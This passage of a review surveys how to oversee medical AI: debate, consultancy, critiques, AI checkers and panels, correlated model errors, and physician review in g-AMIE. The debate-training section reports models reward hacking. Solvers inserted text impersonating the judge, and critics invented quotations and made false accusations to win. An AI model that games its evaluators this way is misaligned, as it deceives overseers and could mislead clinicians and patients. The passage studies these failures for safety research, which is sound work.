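The first AI argues that the patient has enough iron. His ferritin is normal, and the long-lasting inflammation that arthritis causes is a common reason for anaemia. The second AI replies that inflammation also raises ferritin, so a normal value doesn't rule out a shortage, and that another of his blood tests shows marked inflammation. It adds that his blood iron is low. The first AI correctly objects that inflammation alone can lower blood iron. The second then points out that his level of transferrin, the protein that carries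 iron, is high. Transferrin tends to rise in iron deficiency and fall in inflammation.

The doctor could not have produced this argument but can check it by looking up how inflammation affects ferritin and transferrin and reading two numbers in the record. A chatbot that simply answered "his ferritin is normal, so iron deficiency is unlikely" would have given the doctor no reason to do either.

Debate suits this example because a reference book can settle the disputed claims. But in *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues point out that an AI may recognise a pattern without being able to put its reasons into words, and that debate then rewards a wrong answer if it is easier to defend. This could plausibly happen with medical images. An AI could be right that a mole is a melanoma but explain it badly, while its opponent points to an even colour and a smooth border that anyone can see.

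### Free questioning in 2022

Bowman and colleagues tested what happens when people can freely question a chatbot, using one far weaker than today's. Ten people, in two groups of five, each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's help and 100 without it. One group had exam questions from many subjects, and the other had questions about long stories with the five-minute limit. In each group, the researchers excluded one person who did so well alone that they had little need for the chatbot.

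| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who questioned the model beat it by about ten points on both tasks, but they were too sure of some answers. When the researchers combined the four participants' votes on the exam questions, answers with the maximum 99% confidence were right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues warned that the results did not support using the method where the stakes are high, because people sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a doctor usually doesn't.

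In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and offered a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on the questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This suggests that they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

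A person who answers the questions they know and copies a model on the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided work, without detecting any of the model's mistakes on the questions they don't know. Suppose someone working alone knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others, for a score of 55%, and a model is right 65% of the time on every kind of question. With this strategy, the person scores 79%. If the model improves to 98%, and the person is wrong about one in twenty of the answers they thought they knew, the same strategy scores 96.8%, slightly worse than the model alone.

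The message counts are weak evidence by themselves, since people probably ask more about questions they find hard. The story questions showed no such pattern, and the strategy couldn't have worked there because nobody had time to read the story. Participants instead checked the model's answers by asking it for quotations and searching the story for them. A doctor could do the same with a patient's record or a guideline.

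### Showing both sides, and looking things up

The same team ran two experiments of its own. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes the first in detail. In that experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, one each on surgery, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They could question GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which they knew was usually right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half the participants first read AI arguments for both options.

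Participants scored 55% before using the model. Those who only questioned it reached 69%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its initial answers. Those who also read both arguments reached 73%, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

The arguments did help on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. But the arguments also made participants' probability estimates worse. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and the truth (lower is better), was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them.

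One explanation is that reading both sides made people more sceptical of the model in general. They moved less towards its answer, and the experiment found no significant evidence that this effect was larger when the answer was wrong than when it was right. A general warning to distrust AI has the same weakness.

Questioning did expose some mistakes. Participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of them, participants caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation.

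In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, again on surgery, law and Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research.

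The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. Despite around 1,700 hours of research between them, both scored below the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer. The list may not have helped because it was poor. For the answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

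Researching GPT-4's answers also made participants more confident in them, even when they were wrong, although confidence rose less for wrong answers. Many participants treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This is especially dangerous when an answer omits something. A doctor who checks the dose of each recommended drug and finds it correct will grow more confident, and may never find out that the answer left out a vital test.

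### Debate with human judges

In earlier experiments, debate mostly did well when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. These results may show only that debate is a good way to pass on hidden information. A doctor usually has the same record as the AI but lacks the expertise to interpret it, so more recent tests, which focus on what judges already believe, are more relevant.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after a debate or a consultancy. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with scientific sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions. Each procedure had 448 sessions.

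In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", as topics and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, then either read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and then chose again. The AI was Claude Opus 4.5.

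| Study | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies, and consultancy did not. The COVID-19 results include 140 sessions in which the judge began with the right answer and an AI consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge kept the right answer in only 49.3% of them. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates, so having an opponent apparently makes people less likely to be talked out of what they already know.

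Rahman and colleagues report that debate had an advantage over consultancy of 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' result was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage was larger in the mainstream group mainly because consultancy lowered that group's accuracy.

The jump from 41.3% to 57.6% also needs careful interpretation. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points below the consultancy group and below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the debate group's final score runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes 50%, and the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. Domain experts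 had also not checked the statements. The result is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but these judges were still wrong about four times in ten.

Combining the answers of several judges helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing. Confident judgments were also right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgments after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence.

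Neither study compared debate with open consultancy, in which the AI gives its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight procedure beat open consultancy. This gap matters because five commercial AI models chose the right statement in Carro's set about 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. A person who copied any of them would have done far better than the people who read a debate.

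Debate can still be useful. Researchers assign the AI the wrong answer half the time to imitate an AI that nobody can trust, and accepting such an AI's answers would be a bad idea. The comparison in these studies is therefore reasonable if the worry is that an AI might mislead its users on purpose. But if a hospital's AI is usually right and the hospital wants to catch its occasional mistakes, it needs to know whether debate works better than accepting the AI's answer, and so far no study shows that it does.

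### When the judge is a weaker model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use AI models instead, but the results are mixed. In tests by Carro and colleagues, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models could often answer correctly without the debate, so reading it added little useful information and could easily confuse them.

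Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, explain that a very weak judge gains little from debate because, when it can't understand either argument, its choice is close to random. They tried a method in which each of the two AIs identifies the point causing the disagreement, considers the evidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge then sees an agreed answer, or at least a narrower dispute.

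Weak model judges answered 62.1% of expert-level questions correctly with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The method makes the result depend less on the judge and more on the AIs, so if both AIs settle on the same wrong answer, the judge will probably accept it. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the AIs are honestly trying to find the truth, so the method loses much of the protection that debate was meant to provide.

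### Debate as a way to train AI

Debate began as a proposal for training AI, and researchers have made the most progress on that use in 2026. A hospital would buy a model trained this way rather than train one itself. In one common training method, a model answers questions, a second model judges the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the model learns to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. Its answers could then become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

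In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker model give more accurate ratings. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. In debates, a critic also gave its own assessment of the solution, with reasons. The weaker model then labelled the solution right or wrong. They compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its own chosen answer without a critic.

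Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the judges' scores, which give equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, rose by 14.0 to 15.7 points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. One of these gains shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairs.

Debate succeeded only in the pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairs where debate failed, judges did less of their own checking when they could read a critique. In one pair, transcript reviewers found that judges had checked independently in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges were summarising the critic's opinion, much as a person with automation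 bias accepts a machine's output. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

The first critique provided almost all the benefit. Judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they also saw the rebuttals. A single independent critique may therefore be as useful as a full debate for someone who needs a decision quickly.

Elasky and colleagues rated solutions but did not train a model on the ratings. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on a judge's votes, using mathematics problems with known answers. The model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Flash Lite. One copy of the model solved each problem and another criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's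 was the rest, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers kept the known answers out of training and used them only to measure what the model had learned.

Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments also became less careful and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

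With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more. In fields without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't tell when to stop training.

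### Debaters can exploit the judge as well

The critic has the same incentive as the solver to win by any method that works. In early versions of the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words stopped this, but it may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The researchers think that without such restrictions, models trained with debate would probably exploit the judge by default.

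The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. It invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem and put its claims in bold and capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate. This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing, but their critics had not been trained against the judge, and rebuttals may become useful only once a critic has learned to mislead the judge.

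The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, but these critics learned to quibble like the others because they were rewarded for defeating the solver. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

Human reviewers have weaknesses too. A critic that learned to persuade tired doctors might do so with long lists or confident references to guidelines. None of these training experiments used human judges, so it is unknown how quickly a model would find such weaknesses. If invented flaws did persuade reviewers, a hospital would see their false override rate rise.

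### What carries over to a clinic or an emergency room

Most of these experiments offered two answers, one of which was right, but a doctor has no guarantee that the right diagnosis is among those being considered. The man in the invented example might have an inherited condition that makes red cells small, which would never come up in a debate over whether he has iron deficiency or inflammation. A critique is more flexible because it can include a possibility that nobody has proposed.

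The judges also had time, with sessions in the COVID-19 study averaging about 11 minutes. At that rate, a service that issues 400 recommendations a day would need 73 hours of doctors' time daily. Reading one of Carro's debates, which ran to at most 600 words, would take about three minutes, and a 100-word critique perhaps half a minute. Of all the procedures, only a short critique looks practical for routine use in a busy clinic.

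Debate is harder still in an emergency room, where a doctor treating a patient in shock has to act before all the results are back. Two AIs arguing over an incomplete record can't supply the missing facts. Debate might suit decisions that can wait a little, such as whether to send a patient home. A critique could help sooner if it points to something the doctor can check at the bedside, such as an allergy or a pulse.

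It is hard to predict how doctors would compare with the mostly lay participants. Doctors can check more of the claims, which should help them recognise a bad argument. But they may have less to learn from a debate and more confidence in their first opinion. In Carro's study, people who were less confident beforehand gained slightly more from debate, though this could be chance.

Breaking a claim into small checks should work with any reviewer, provided the claim can be divided that way. Zhang and colleagues worked out mathematically when such checks justify accepting an AI's claim. Each check needs a known chance of exposing an error, whatever the AI says in its defence. Suppose an AI states that all 12 doses on a medication list are right, but one is wrong. A doctor who checks five at random has a 42% chance of finding the error. Choosing at random matters because the AI's explanations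 could otherwise steer the doctor towards the doses that are right.

More checks catch more errors, but they also give the doctor more chances to reject a good list by mistake. If the doctor wrongly faults 1% of correct doses and checks all 12, they will reject a faultless list 11% of the time. A diagnosis is harder to divide up because no fixed list of facts together makes it true. Zhang and colleagues tested related procedures only in simulations between AI models, without people.

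There is little evidence that these methods are in routine use. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that no leading AI company has been documented using scalable oversight procedures such as debate in production. Their claim does not cover hospitals or emergency services. The exception is free questioning, which people do whenever they ask a chatbot a follow-up question.

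A hospital trying critiques can adapt the two conditions Elasky and colleagues identified. It can first test whether the critic spots errors in past cases better than the hospital's reviewers do. If so, it can run a planted-error test in which half the reviewers see only the AI's answer and the other half also see a critique. Some critiques should be wrong, because otherwise a reviewer who accepts every objection would look like one who checks them.

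## Using other AI systems as checkers

Even a 100-word critique takes half a minute to read for a doctor, who then has to decide whether its objections are sound. A hospital could give that job to an AI checker, a second AI system that reviews, scores or revises the output of the first. The main attraction is speed. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic review, describes an experiment in which a model scored a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while a physician took about ten minutes. But a checker only makes patients safer if it catches mistakes that the doctor would miss.

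### Ways to arrange the check

Suppose a chatbot answers the family doctor's question about an abnormal blood count but leaves out an important test. In self-review, the same model rereads and revises its answer. It may add the test if it left it out by chance, but probably won't if it never learned that the test matters. In a serial chain, a different model revises the answer. In a parallel ensemble, several models answer the question separately and a final model merges their answers, so the merged answer includes the test if at least one model proposed it and the final model kept it.

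A panel of models can also score an answer without rewriting it. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score medical answers from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm, such as wrong information or loss of privacy. They took the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and labelled an answer critical if any median reached 0.4. The panel labelled 13.4% of the answers to a set of US medical exam questions as critical. The median limits the influence of one or two unusual models, and the models did differ widely. One model's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average. But the median doesn't help if three of the five models miss the same harm, and one of the five had written the answers being scored.

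A tiered system passes difficult cases upwards, as a nurse might call a doctor and the doctor a specialist. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) assigns these roles to general-purpose models in up to three tiers. Each model outputs a risk rating, a confidence level and a recommendation on whether to escalate the case. One request is enough to trigger escalation, although the next tier can send the case back. A final model makes the decision based on all the assessments.

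This system beat the alternatives on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2%. On the triage scenarios in one benchmark, it scored 62.0%, compared with 57.1% for the best alternative. These scenarios test whether a system chooses the option that fits a given ethical principle, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better medical decisions. The researchers also had six doctors work through 20 triage scenarios. Adding the doctors' feedback raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 60%, but that is only four more correct answers, which is too few to show much.

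Performance fell most when the researchers removed the lowest tier, and using the strongest models only in that tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. A case that the lowest tier passes as safe never reaches the others, so a hospital that saved money by putting a cheap model first would weaken the most important tier.

### How NOHARM measures harm

NOHARM, the benchmark Wu and colleagues built from Stanford's electronic consultations, provides the best clinical evidence on AI checkers. The severe-error rates given earlier come from it.

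The benchmark has 100 basic cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and 1,000 variations that change details such as the patient's medical history without changing the right advice. All the models did worse on the variations, so their advice depended partly on irrelevant details. The four clinical tools that search medical references were more stable than the general models and had the lowest rates of severe error.

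NOHARM scores answers against a list of things a doctor might do in each case. To build it, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations and condensed the results into 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians rated each action for the harm of doing it or of leaving it out, and an error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe. The list may lack an important action that none of the eight models proposed, in which case NOHARM would not penalise an AI for omitting it.

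The main score combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the AI's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall (R) is the share of appropriate actions that the AI recommended. Both give severe errors 24 times the weight of mild ones. The combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A plan that covers only half of what the patient needs scores 67% even if every recommendation in it is appropriate, so a cautious AI can't get a high score by recommending little.

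### Physicians and AI teams on the same cases

Wu and colleagues gave 101 US generalist physicians six of these cases each. The physicians had only conventional resources for two cases, could also chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and could use any tool for the other two. They scored higher when they had access to AI, but physicians who used it still scored lower than many AI systems alone.

The chats help explain why. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or GPT-5.4's. The physicians and the AI evidently missed different things. A checker that compared the finished plan with the chat and listed what the physician had left out would be easy to build and worth testing.

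The researchers also tested self-review, serial chains and parallel ensembles with leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some combinations did worse than a single model, and gains depended on having a strong final reviewer. With the same final reviewer and number of models, reviewing another developer's model beat self-review by 2.6 points on the combined score. The choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix of developers.

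In both designs, the strongest model should be where most decisions become final. That is the end of a chain, because every answer reaches the final model, but the start of a tiered system, because most cases stop at the first tier.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The cases were written outpatient questions, mostly not urgent, and the specialists who rated the actions worked mainly at academic hospitals. The automated grader often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might not expect a chatbot to cover. The error rates are therefore better for comparing systems than for predicting how many patients would come to harm.

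### Showing the checker's rating to a doctor

The AI teams in NOHARM worked without a doctor. Qazi and colleagues' second trial, posted in June 2026, tested whether a checker helps doctors catch errors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six.

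One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations, and a rating for each case with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was averaged from three language models of different families. Reviewers graded the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group an answer came from, and the group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

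This result is encouraging because it comes from a direct clinical test of AI-assisted oversight. The traffic light is probably more useful than the general warning because it can change from case to case, but the trial can't confirm this because the same physicians saw both. The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, the gain on those was about 15 points.

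The trial's main weakness is that people planted the errors. The three rating models would probably have answered many of these cases correctly, so a wrong recommendation would have stood out to them. A mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own may come from a gap in its training data that the other models share. The doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong answer, which could be worse than no light at all. A repeat of the trial should use mistakes that the AI made itself.

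### Looking for errors in clinical notes

A checker can also look for errors in notes that people have written. *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining debate with medical references. Two AI "experts" read each note, one with passages from the Mayo Clinic's health pages and the other with passages from WebMD. If they disagree, each responds to the other's argument. An AI judge then decides from the arguments and references, without seeing the note. Finally, fixed rules cancel poorly supported alarms, such as those where neither expert has named both the wrong term and its replacement.

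They tested the system on 597 notes, 311 of which contained an error that medical experts had inserted. The table shows results with GPT-4o when the prompt included a few worked examples. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| System | Errors caught | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One model with Mayo Clinic references | 28% | 11% |
| Debate without references | 80% | 70% |
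| BLUEmed | 64% | 25% |

Debate alone caught the most errors, but mainly because it flagged most notes. BLUEmed was much better at telling correct notes from incorrect ones and classified 69.1% of them correctly. It would still raise too many alarms in a hospital, where most notes are correct. If 5% of notes contained an error of this kind, BLUEmed would catch 32 of the 50 errors in 1,000 notes and flag about 240 correct notes. About seven in eight alarms would be false, and staff would probably start to ignore them. You et al. accept that the system isn't accurate enough to work alone and suggest using it to flag notes for clinicians.

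Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 did not fix this, and accuracy fell to 61.5%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the share of errors caught from 63% to 83% but cut accuracy from 69% to 54%, because the system flagged far more of the correct notes. A hospital that changes a checker's model or prompt should therefore retest the checker from the beginning.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

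Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of an AI's errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But some errors are hard for every model, so misses tend to coincide. If m is the share of errors that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 12% of errors, three times as many as if their misses were independent. The second checker misses 60% of the errors that get past the first, compared with 20% of all errors. With a correlation of 1, the second checker catches none of the errors that the first misses.

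Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation among nine models from seven developers. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes, the number of independent models that would be worth as much as the panel. For k models it is

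effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which gives 2.2 for the nine. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, whereas models with the same accuracy that erred independently would almost never all be wrong at once. Some of these questions have debatable answers, so the figures for medical errors could be quite different. Still, a hospital shouldn't treat a panel's unanimous agreement as proof that an answer is correct.

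Buying models from different companies only partly reduces the risk that they share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, despite having no publicly known connection.

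In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that, across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that high accuracy itself produces. Better models make fewer mistakes, but another good model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Similarity also distorts the scores that models give each other. In one of Goel's examples, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so a hospital that used the Qwen judge to choose between them would have chosen the less accurate model.

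### Is a panel worth having?

Recent tests of panels are mostly discouraging. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model panels judged answers correctly 89.61% of the time, and the best single model 89.55%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no clear advantage for a panel on any of seven sets of ratings. It also examined 83 cases where one judge had been confidently wrong, and in 82 of them the median verdict of three stronger models was the same wrong answer. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the human labels, but that would also be a problem because tests of checkers depend on those labels.

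Some evidence does favor panels. Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller, cheaper models agreed with human judgments more closely than GPT-4 did. A panel is a reasonable safeguard for buyers who don't know which model is best, but those who have tested the models on their own cases will often do as well with the best one alone.

Checkers that work in different ways should share fewer mistakes. For this reason, BLUEmed gave each of its two experts separate references, although both ran on the same model. Ordinary software that compares each dose with a pharmacy table would be even more independent, but it could only catch errors that someone had written a rule for.

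### Who checks the checker?

A hospital could use a third AI to test the checker, but then someone would have to test the third AI. Genovese and colleagues warn of a "recursive trust cascade", in which AI systems certify one another without human oversight. At some point, people have to judge a sample of cases themselves.

Researchers often do little to validate AI judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies that used language models to judge medical AI. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the others had a median of three. Thirty-six of the 49 did not test the judge for bias, and 27 used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges. If a GPT judge approves a GPT answer, the answer may be right, or both models may lack the same knowledge, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

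One way to limit the problem is to give the checker a fairly simple task, as NOHARM does. Its automated grader decides whether an answer includes a particular action, after specialists have already decided whether that action is appropriate. Wu and colleagues compared the grader with 1,410 labels from three physicians. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.804, while the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.784. This is good evidence that a model can do this matching, but it doesn't show that a model could replace the specialists.

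AI checkers do worse on harder judgments, especially when looking for omissions. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which five open models, all now old, assessed answers to patients' questions. The models matched the clinicians' label 97.6% of the time on average when judging whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68.2% of the time when judging whether something was missing. Since most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, a checker could have excellent overall agreement with doctors and still miss most of the severe errors.

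Doctors may not provide a firm standard either. Kim, Jeong and colleagues asked their six doctors how confident they were that the tiered system had identified the main safety risks, and the doctors' ratings did not consistently agree. Specific questions, such as whether a particular test should have been ordered, would probably produce more reliable labels. The specialists should answer them before seeing the checker's verdict, since automation bias can affect them too.

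Sample size matters because severe errors are uncommon. If an AI makes a severe error in 3% of cases, a random sample of 500 cases will contain about 15. A checker that catches 12 of them has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 96%. Evaluators can quickly get more errors to test with by planting them, but planted errors may be easier for a checker to catch than the AI's own.

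The sample should include plenty of real answers that the checker approved, because these will contain any mistakes the checker shares with the AI. If specialists examine 300 of these answers, chosen at random, and find no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. For a checker that approved 400 recommendations a day, that would mean up to four severe errors every day.

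## Deciding which cases a clinician must review

Even with a good AI checker, a hospital has to decide which cases a clinician should also see. Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a day and its AI is wrong in 200 of them. Reviewing every case for three minutes would take clinicians 500 hours a day, or about 63 eight-hour shifts.

Some services do have clinicians review everything, on a smaller scale. The telehealth company Alan assigns a general practitioner to every conversation with its chatbot, Mo, and the doctor has 15 minutes to rate each reply. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the availability of clinicians limits how far such a service can grow.

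A hospital can decide which cases a human reviews in three ways. It can require human approval for a whole class of actions, such as every diagnosis. It can have the AI pass a case to a human when the AI is uncertain, which is called escalation. Or it can let the AI act and have a human audit a random sample of cases afterwards.

### Approving every diagnosis: g-AMIE

Vedadi and colleagues built their system, g-AMIE, around the first rule. It is a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, that interviews patients but leaves all medical advice to a physician. It works in four steps:

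1. A dialogue agent questions the patient by text. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that would help distinguish between them. At the end, it summarises what it has learned and asks the patient to correct any mistakes.
2. A guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, the guardrail agent rewrites it, making up to three attempts.
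3. Another agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: what the patient reports, what examinations and tests show, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript and edits it where necessary. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation, and remains responsible for the decision.

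The physician can do the last step at any time, so nobody has to be on call while the patient types.

To test the system, actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each scenario was run three times, with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). The human interviewers also had to withhold advice and write a note. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had done each interview.

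| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis was right | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Experts rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

These scores don't show that g-AMIE is the better clinician. Physicians learn to work towards a diagnosis while they talk to a patient, but in this study they had to communicate by text and withhold their diagnosis, with no training in the procedure. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians and that the two control groups serve only to put g-AMIE's results in context. An AI also scored the diagnoses in the second row, and Google's parent company funded the study.

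The reviewing physicians' edits to the notes are more relevant to oversight. They improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Edits tended to improve the human interviewers' diagnoses, which were worse to begin with. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since a very good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than better. But the pattern also matches the break-even formula, which predicts that the better the AI is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it.

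The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they improved its recommendations for follow-up. They thought there was a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read across all three groups. But independent raters found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans, and judged that the reviewers had not made the right edits to 43.3% of g-AMIE's messages. The reviewers had no training in the task, and they may have edited for purposes the raters didn't score, such as billing.

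Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation. The consultation times come from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, the same physicians could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. That would be a large gain for a clinic with a waiting list, but a service with 10,000 cases a day would still need a very large number of reviewers. Mandatory approval makes most sense for a limited set of actions where a mistake would be severe or hard to undo.

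### AMIE with real patients

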